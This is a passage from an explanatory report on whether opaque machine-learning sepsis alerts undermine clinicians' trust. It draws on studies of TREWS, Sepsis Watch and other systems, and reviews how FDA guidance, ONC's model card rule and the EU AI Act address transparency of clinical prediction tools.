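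Such warnings would have to be rare, or staff would learn to ignore them. Keeping them rare is easier with seven inputs than with 97.

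## Whether opacity undermines clinicians' trust

Many people expect clinicians to distrust a sepsis score that they can't follow. Kotter and colleagues write in *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score* that hospitals use machine-learning models for sepsis less than point scores, partly because the models are harder to interpret. The reasoning behind this expectation goes roughly like this:

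1. Clinicians have to answer for their decisions to patients, to colleagues and sometimes in court.
2. To answer for a decision, they must be able to question the grounds for it.
3. Nobody can question an opaque score.
4. So clinicians will not rely on an opaque score, or should not.

The last step concludes both that clinicians will not trust an opaque score and that they should not. The first conclusion is a prediction, which researchers can test by watching what clinicians do. The second is a claim about what is justified, and it could be true even if every clinician followed an opaque score. Clinicians could also refuse a score they have good reason to use.

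### What clinicians say they want

In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The interviewers asked them to imagine an unexpected warning, such as a cardiac arrest alarm for a patient who had given no cause for concern. The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues, which fits the first two steps of the argument. They wanted to know which features had driven the prediction, how certain the prediction was and what information about the patient the model lacked. They would accept a less accurate model if they could see why it underperformed.

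One junior clinician said you can still use a number without an explanation, but it counts for less in the decision than a number you understand. The clinicians also said they would keep using a tool only if it remained accurate for their own patients. The tools were hypothetical, so the clinicians had not used them, and the researchers had chosen people who already knew something about machine learning.

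In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of acute care, 79% of respondents said that understanding how AI produces its output increases their trust, while only 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. The researchers interpret this gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency, but the two questions measure different things, so the gap can't show a causal link. The margins of error imply a sample of only about 60 people.

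### Alerts in daily use

TREWS, the machine-learning sepsis system described earlier, offers a better test because clinicians used it without understanding it. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, researchers interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a community hospital that had used TREWS for at least six months. None of them fully understood the machine learning, and some wrongly believed that it checked readings against fixed thresholds. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the clinicians didn't think that following the logic of a particular alert would change their decision.

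All 20 clinicians preferred TREWS to the hospital's previous alert, a readable rule based on SIRS. They remembered the old alert as repetitive and often wrong. One doctor found it "irritating" because it prompted them to order another lactate test every time they opened the patient's chart. The clinicians had come to trust TREWS by watching it work, hearing colleagues recommend it and learning how the developers had tested it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study were similar to the doctor's own.

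Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, while most earlier systems reported response rates between 6% and 45%. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so the 89% rate measures attention to the alerts rather than belief in them.

TREWS was also a fairly easy test of whether clinicians would trust an opaque score. It lists the inputs that contributed to an alert, so it isn't completely opaque, although busy clinicians had little time to explore such features. After early feedback from staff, the developers made it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. Clinicians could then usually see for themselves that something was wrong, but they got the warning later. The researchers also had a stake in the result. One of them, Suchi Saria, founded and runs the clinical AI company Bayesian Health, according to NEJM AI's *Dr.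 Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care*.

Staff at a teaching hospital in Philadelphia were much less impressed by their machine-learning alert, Early Warning System 2.0. Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019), in *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, surveyed them within six hours of each alert. Only 16% of the doctors who replied found the alert helpful.

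On its own, this looks like support for the prediction. But the same health system had earlier used a readable alert, which went off when a patient met at least four criteria for SIRS and organ dysfunction, according to a summary by the critical care doctor Elaine Chen. Staff hadn't thought much of that one either, as Guidi and colleagues (2015) found in *Clinician Perception of the Effectiveness of an Automated Early Warning and Response System*. The doctors' figures here include other senior clinicians, such as nurse practitioners:

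| | Readable rule (247 alerts) | Machine learning (362 alerts) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses who found the alert helpful | 40% | 42% |
| Doctors who found the alert helpful | 33% | 16% |
| Nurses who reported a change in care | 56% | 30% |
| Doctors who reported a change in care | 44% | 9% |

Nurses found the two alerts about equally helpful, while doctors were half as likely to find the machine-learning alert helpful. Opacity may explain some of that drop, but the surveys also differed. Guidi and colleagues surveyed clinicians within two hours of an alert, one month after their system went live. Ginestra and colleagues ran their survey five months after their system went live, and only 30% of the doctors replied.

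The complaints also suggest a problem other than opacity. In *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, a conference abstract on the newer system, clinicians who found the system unhelpful said it reacted to irrelevant findings and to abnormalities they already knew about. In the full study, only 13% of doctors learned anything new about the patient after an alert.

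### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina tried a model that gives no explanations for its predictions. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how they built the model, Sepsis Watch, a neural network that estimates every hour whether a patient will meet sepsis criteria within the next four hours. They chose not to add explanations, partly because experts often disagree about who has sepsis. The information sheet for staff describes the model as "not interpretable".

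Emergency doctors never see the score. Instead, the hospital uses this procedure:

1. A nurse from the rapid response team watches a tablet that shows each emergency patient as a coloured card. The card turns red when the risk score is above 60%.
2. The nurse phones the emergency doctor about each red-card patient and each patient who already meets sepsis criteria.
3. The doctor decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis.
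4. If so, the nurse follows the patient until staff have completed the recommended treatment.

The PPV at the red-card threshold was 20%.

Duke chose phone calls because an earlier alert had gone badly. It popped up more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. That alert appears to have used NEWS, so staff were dismissing a score they could have added up themselves.

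The team tried to earn trust by other means. They trained the model on Duke's own records and compared it with simple scores and other models. Before the launch, they ran it silently for three months while four clinicians who had helped design it tried it out. They registered a clinical trial with predefined outcomes and discussed switching the system off if it missed its targets. They also trained nurses one to one and created a full-time job working with the clinical staff.

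*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors, starting about four months after the launch. The nurses overwhelmingly considered Sepsis Watch more accurate than NEWS, but the doctors were less convinced. One had noticed that ordering blood cultures seemed to bring a phone call about an hour later, which suggests the same problem as in Epic's first model. Another had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them. Doctors also disliked being interrupted to hear something they already knew. Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped develop the system, so their colleagues may have been less positive.

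Opacity caused some of the trouble. Doctors asked why a patient who didn't look septic was at high risk, and the nurses couldn't tell them. Nurses also felt uncomfortable calling about a patient when the record was nearly empty, and often waited for more information. The model could identify high-risk patients within the first hour, so waiting reduced the advantage it was supposed to provide.

Nurses got into the habit of reading the patient's record before phoning the doctor, although nobody had designed this step. This let them give clinical reasons for concern, such as a cough and a raised lactate. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs an explanation but a model's output doesn't, and that someone has to connect the two. This weakens the third step of the argument, because a doctor who can't question the score can still question the nurse's case for acting on it.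 However, the hospital has to pay for the nurse.

### Other causes of distrust

Staff disliked all three readable alerts in these studies, and their reactions to the three machine-learning systems ranged from enthusiastic to poor. Being readable wasn't enough to win trust, and TREWS did well among users who didn't understand it. But these comparisons can't isolate the effect of opacity, because TREWS and Sepsis Watch came with training, local testing and developers who answered questions, which the alerts they replaced may have lacked. A hospital could find out more by giving every ward the same alerts but showing the workings on only half the wards.

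False alarms probably undermine clinicians' trust more than opacity does. In *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review of staff views, clinicians blamed frequent false alarms and low precision as well as complexity and a lack of transparency. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, reports that too many unspecific alerts wear down trust even when the prediction is accurate, although its examples come from medication safety.

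Clinicians who judge a score by their own experience could reasonably think it is useless if they see only false alarms, whether or not the hospital has published the formula. If a score has a PPV of 5%, a doctor who sees ten alerts has a 60% chance of never seeing a correct one (0.95¹⁰). With a PPV of 20%, the chance falls to 11%.

Alerts are hard to time well. Doctors learn nothing new from a late alert, and *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, a field study of a heart and lung surgery intensive-care unit, concludes that staff will adopt only predictions they couldn't easily have made themselves. But a very early alert can be hard to believe. A nurse at Duke said that emergency doctors didn't want to treat patients whose vital signs were stable, even though the purpose of the alerts was to catch patients before they became unstable.

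Opacity hurts most when a model flags a patient who otherwise seems well. *Stop comparing spells*, a 2026 paper in defence of reasoning about mechanisms, describes a hypothetical model that flags a patient with normal vital signs and no obvious infection. Whether the doctor should act depends on why the model flagged the patient. It may have detected a subtle early trend or learned a quirk of its training data. NEWS2 would score this patient zero and raise no alarm. So the alerts that could add the most to what a doctor knows are also the hardest to check against other evidence.

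Opacity might even increase reliance among some staff. In *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm*, Ramesh, Boussina and colleagues surveyed users of COMPOSER, the neural network for sepsis used in San Diego. Staff generally received it well, and those with less experience were more likely to see a benefit. They may in fact gain more, since they have more to learn about sepsis. But *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, a 2025 review, warns that less experienced clinicians are the most likely to rely too heavily on a model they can't interpret.

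### Whether proven reliability is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that whether clinicians are justified in using an opaque score should depend more on careful testing than on explanation. One reason is that medicine already depends on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still aren't sure how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Another is that convincing theories about the body have led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful.

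Liam McCoy and colleagues took a similar view in 2022, pointing out that evidence-based medicine already ranks good trials above reasoning about mechanisms. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) argued that belief in an opaque model's results could be justified if developers have checked and validated the model, it holds up under varied conditions, experts have assessed it, and it has a record of success. They added that a reliable result doesn't settle what a doctor should do, because treatment decisions also involve values.

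The comparison with drugs is imperfect because an aspirin tablet is much the same in every hospital, while a score's accuracy depends on the patients, how staff record readings and which tests they order. The accuracy of Epic's model varied widely between hospitals for reasons like these. Cynthia Rudin and other critics of opaque models can fairly object that a score with "proven reliability" may have been proven reliable only at other hospitals.

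However, this objection applies to readable scores too, since NEWS also did much better at Stanford than in Boston. Hospitals should test any score on their own patients, as Duke did. The need for local testing makes London's standard harder to meet, but it isn't a reason to abandon that standard.

The second objection concerns individual patients. Sendak and colleagues compare their model to a laboratory test, which doctors use without knowing how it works. But a lactate result usually gives the doctor a new fact about the patient, while a risk score largely recombines facts the doctor may have already considered.

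Suppose a score with a PPV of 20% flags a patient, and the doctor then notices that the patient is newly confused. If the score hasn't taken the confusion into account, and new confusion then triples the odds of sepsis among flagged patients, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. If the score has already counted the confusion in full, the probability is still 20%. A doctor who doesn't know what the score includes can't choose between these figures, however reliable the score is on average. Rudin argued in 2019 that people struggle to combine an opaque model's output with information from outside it.

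A list of the model's inputs would solve much of this problem without making the model interpretable, and it would have helped the Duke doctor who suspected that blood cultures were triggering the calls. The American Medical Association says in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that developers should be able to explain their tools to others. Developers could do that without explaining each alert to every nurse.

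Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard defend interpretable models on more practical grounds. They argue that patients benefit from a model only if doctors and patients interpret its output well, so a slightly less accurate model that people understand could lead to better care. This is possible but needs evidence, and the experiments on explanations give little reason to assume that people who see a model's workings will use it better.

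How much a doctor needs to understand a score depends on what it is used for. If an alert only sends a nurse to look at a patient, a false alarm takes up a few minutes, and local evidence that the score is reliable is probably enough. A doctor needs to understand more before starting antibiotics in a patient who looks well, because the score may be the only reason to treat. A low score from an opaque model is also a poor reason to stop worrying about a patient who looks ill, since the doctor can't tell whether the score accounts for whatever seems wrong.

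### Trust that matches the score

*Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025) reports agreement among experts that people should promote only warranted trust, meaning trust with good grounds. For a risk score, that means relying on it as much as its reliability justifies. At Duke, for example, a doctor would trust the model too much by treating every red card as a diagnosis, and too little by ignoring the calls.

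Some writers object to using the word "trust" for AI. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a 2025 review, describes a proposal to speak of "confidence" instead, because trust implies that someone is acting in your interest. Hatherley argued in 2020 that people can rely on AI but can't properly trust it. Whichever word people use, the practical question is whether opacity makes clinicians less willing to rely on a score.

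Clinicians can get closer to warranted trust with practice. Sendak and colleagues think staff may have believed Sepsis Watch too readily at first and then adjusted. Sandhu and colleagues want clinicians to stay somewhat sceptical, and found that even doctors who doubted an alert would watch the patient more closely or order tests sooner. But clinicians learn slowly from experience when sepsis is rare and nobody tells them how a case turned out. Several doctors at Duke asked for this feedback, including on cases they had missed and the model had detected.

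People can also trust a simple score too much. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* calls the appeal of early warning scores intuitive, since it seems logical that predicting a crisis would help prevent it. It quotes a 2019 review by Gerry and colleagues, who warned that these scores might have a "detrimental effect on patient care" if they don't perform as expected. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that NEWS2 was based on expert opinion and produces many false alarms.

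A nurse can check every point in a NEWS2 total of 5 without learning how often patients with such a total have sepsis. On the St. Louis wards, these patients seldom had it. People may also trust a total because it can be checked, even if nobody has checked it. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* describes a simulation in which only 11% of trained nurses correctly calculated MEWS, an older point score.

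Duke's one-page sheet for Sepsis Watch lists the model's accuracy, its intended use, the settings where nobody has tested it, and when staff should stop using it. Hospitals could give nurses a similar sheet for NEWS2, with figures from their own wards.

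## What the law requires clinicians to be shown

Duke's team wrote its information sheet for Sepsis Watch years before any federal rule required vendors to disclose such facts about predictive tools in health records. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration now regulates some decision software as a medical device, and a separate federal programme certifies health-record systems. Both sets of rules affect what clinicians can learn about a sepsis score. The European Union's AI Act will add further duties. None of these laws requires that a clinician be able to trace how a score was calculated from its inputs.

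### The independent-review test

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision software out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that exempt software has to meet:

1. It is not intended to analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from laboratory instruments or monitoring equipment.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
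3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The independent-review condition is the closest American device law comes to a test of whether a clinician can check a score. The FDA's guidance on it isn't binding, but it shows companies how the agency interprets the statute. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of the software's purpose, inputs, general method, development data and validation results. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected values for the patient.

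These recommendations apply to proprietary software too, so a vendor that wants the exemption can't keep its inputs secret. They also cover software of any complexity and don't include making it simpler. One of the FDA's worked examples, in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the test because the doctor can't tell which information it used, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. A list of influential inputs might well fix the last problem, even if it hid interactions between them, as a Shapley display does. The test therefore mainly addresses secrecy, and it addresses complexity only as far as an explanation can.

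### Why sepsis alerts fail it

Time is the deciding factor for sepsis alerts. The FDA's 2022 guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, treated software for time-critical decisions as directing clinicians instead of giving them recommendations, so such software failed the third condition. It also failed the independent-review condition, because a clinician was unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA gave software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a device. A risk score for a specific disease also failed the third condition, for a similar reason.

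The law firm King & Spalding objected in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) that the agency had added requirements to the third condition that Congress never wrote. The four conditions indeed don't mention urgency.

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. It made several changes that matter here:

- Urgency no longer counts against software under the third condition.
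- The sentence about disease risk scores is gone.
- If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives just that one, provided it meets the other conditions.
- Vendors can describe their "general approach". The 2022 version asked for a summary of the logic or methods, which is now only an example of what a description could include.

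Sepsis alerts gained almost nothing. The FDA still lists them as devices, and now cites both the third condition and the independent-review condition. In the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed that urgency still matters for independent review. Urgency also limits the new leniency, which covers software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if the prediction is for the next 24 hours.

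Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes urgency as a new element of the independent-review condition, although the 2022 text already included it there. As the law firm correctly notes, the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". The FDA listed the January version of the guidance as final in September 2026.

### NEWS2 and boosted trees under the test

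The FDA's guidance doesn't mention NEWS2, but its examples suggest how the test would apply to a calculator and to a sepsis alert based on boosted trees:

| Condition | NEWS2 calculator | Boosted-tree sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Probably met if a nurse enters one set of readings | Doubtful if it uses hourly readings |
| Medical information | Met | Doubtful for the same reason |
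| Recommendations only | Arguable | Not met |
| Independent review | Easy to review, but may still fail on urgency | Not met |

The FDA probably won't enforce device rules against a calculator that only adds up points, because it has a separate policy of not enforcing them against simple medical calculators, such as those for the Glasgow Coma Scale.

But the FDA would probably treat both an automatic NEWS2 alarm for sepsis and the tree model as devices, because they would support the same urgent decision. According to Innolitics, the agency's examples of devices also include software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration. NICE asks staff to recalculate NEWS2 at least that often for patients at moderate or high risk.

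The FDA's reason is that people in a hurry rely too heavily on automated suggestions. This worry is fair for a model with hundreds of trees but less convincing for NEWS2, which a nurse can check quickly. Under the FDA's reasoning, a vendor gets no exemption for making its sepsis alarm readable. A tree model for a slower decision, such as planning check-ups after discharge, could in principle qualify if the vendor described it well enough.

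There is still a good argument for putting a readable alarm through device review, which at least requires the company to measure how often the alarm is wrong.

### What authorisation asks for instead

When the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore in April 2024, it created a new category for software that helps predict or diagnose sepsis. Companies with products in this category have to:

- test the software on representative patients whose data they did not use to build it, and report results by hospital and demographic group
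- test how the output changes when inputs change or are missing
- show that the intended users can interpret the results correctly
- monitor performance after release and have a procedure for telling users about it

The labelling must describe the inputs and outputs in detail, summarise the development data and validation results, and list situations where the software may perform worse. It must also warn clinicians not to rely on the output alone to decide whether a patient has sepsis.

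These rules reduce secrecy about inputs and evidence, but they don't require the company to show how the model combines the inputs. They deal with complexity through testing, much as London recommended. For example, the company has to study how changes to the inputs affect the output, but it doesn't have to show a nurse how much a mistyped pulse changed a particular score.

The FDA's published summary of the ImmunoScore, reproduced by Innolitics, names all 22 inputs and gives technical settings for the model's 1,000 trees, but not the trees themselves. The product's screen links to an explanation of how the model works and how to read the result. Clinicians may need that explanation because the "high" category runs from 30.6 to 87.2 and a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis.

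The FDA (2026) cleared another product in this category on 30 April, the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device. It comes from the company that Suchi Saria, one of the TREWS researchers, founded. The agency found it "substantially equivalent" to the ImmunoScore, although the two differ a good deal:

| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health device |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Up to 22 | 115 |
| Patients | Adults with suspected sepsis and a blood culture order | Adults in acute care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis |
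| Timing | One result per order | Updates within an hour of new data |
| Main output | Score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories | "Sepsis Risk High" flag |
| Explanation | Readings that raised or lowered the score | Summary of factors that may have contributed |

Having five times as many inputs evidently did not prevent the device from being cleared. The inputs include orders for medications, procedures and specialist consultations, so the device could have the same leakage problem as Epic's first model. A hospital can at least learn from the public summary that the device uses such orders, and ask the company how well the device performs before clinicians have acted.

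### The model card rule and its proposed repeal

ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme for health-record software, finalised a rule called HTI-1 in late 2023. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes the rule's disclosure duties as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. Since the start of 2025, the rule has required vendors to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply as part of a certified system. ONC calls this set a "model card", and the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares it to a nutrition label.

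The card covers the tool's purpose, intended patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance and maintenance. The regulation requires vendors to disclose whether the tool uses certain kinds of information, including race, sex and date of birth, but it doesn't require a full list of inputs. A doctor could therefore find out whether a score already accounts for age, but not necessarily whether it uses antibiotic orders.

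HTI-1 addresses secrecy but not complexity, since a vendor could complete the card for a model that nobody can follow. It also doesn't require the vendor to show the information to a nurse who is responding to an alert.

In December 2025, the US health department announced HTI-5, a proposal to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven (HHS, 2025). One of the revisions would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. In August 2026, The Regulatory Review still described the repeal as pending. Unless ONC has issued a final rule since then, those requirements remain in force as of December 2026.

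ONC wants to reduce costs for vendors and healthcare providers. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports two further reasons for the proposal: a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Compiling 31 facts for every tool and keeping them up to date is expensive, especially for small companies. More information may also do little to help a busy clinician catch errors.

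But the duties had applied for less than a year when ONC proposed the repeal, which left little time to show any benefit. A model card may also be most useful to the people who choose a hospital's software, especially at a small hospital that can't run its own validation study.

Vendors can also argue that disclosure gives away trade secrets. Epic narrowed down a long list of candidate features for its second model, and a competitor who knew the final selection could skip much of that work. The argument is strongest against publishing a model's weights or trees, which neither HTI-1 nor the FDA's sepsis rules require, and weaker against naming inputs. The ImmunoScore's 22 inputs are public, but a competitor would still need the patient data and the trained model to reproduce its scores.

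The repeal would matter less for sepsis tools that the FDA has reviewed, because their labelling must still describe the inputs and validation. If a vendor supplies a tool that the FDA has not reviewed, the model card may be the only description of it that federal rules require.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. This will usually include machine-learning software that warns of sepsis.

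Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it, here the hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known limitations and, where relevant, the input data and any features that help explain the output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

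The Act addresses secrecy, and it goes further on complexity than the American rules because it requires systems to be designed so that people can interpret the output. But someone can interpret an output without being able to follow the calculation. The Act doesn't ban boosted trees, and a vendor could argue that a Shapley display and good instructions are enough to meet the requirement.

Article 86 gives patients, not clinicians, a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on certain listed uses of AI. The patient can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The listed uses include emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general, so a sepsis alert on an ordinary ward would probably fall outside this right.

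A NEWS2 calculator probably falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. The definition depends on how the rules were made, not on how easy they are to read, so a short point score that a computer learned from data might still count as AI.

The Act originally applied the high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to start the duties on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage. The Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would no longer apply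 to them directly. Under either the old date or the new one, as of December 2026, makers of sepsis software regulated as a medical device do not yet have to meet the high-risk duties.
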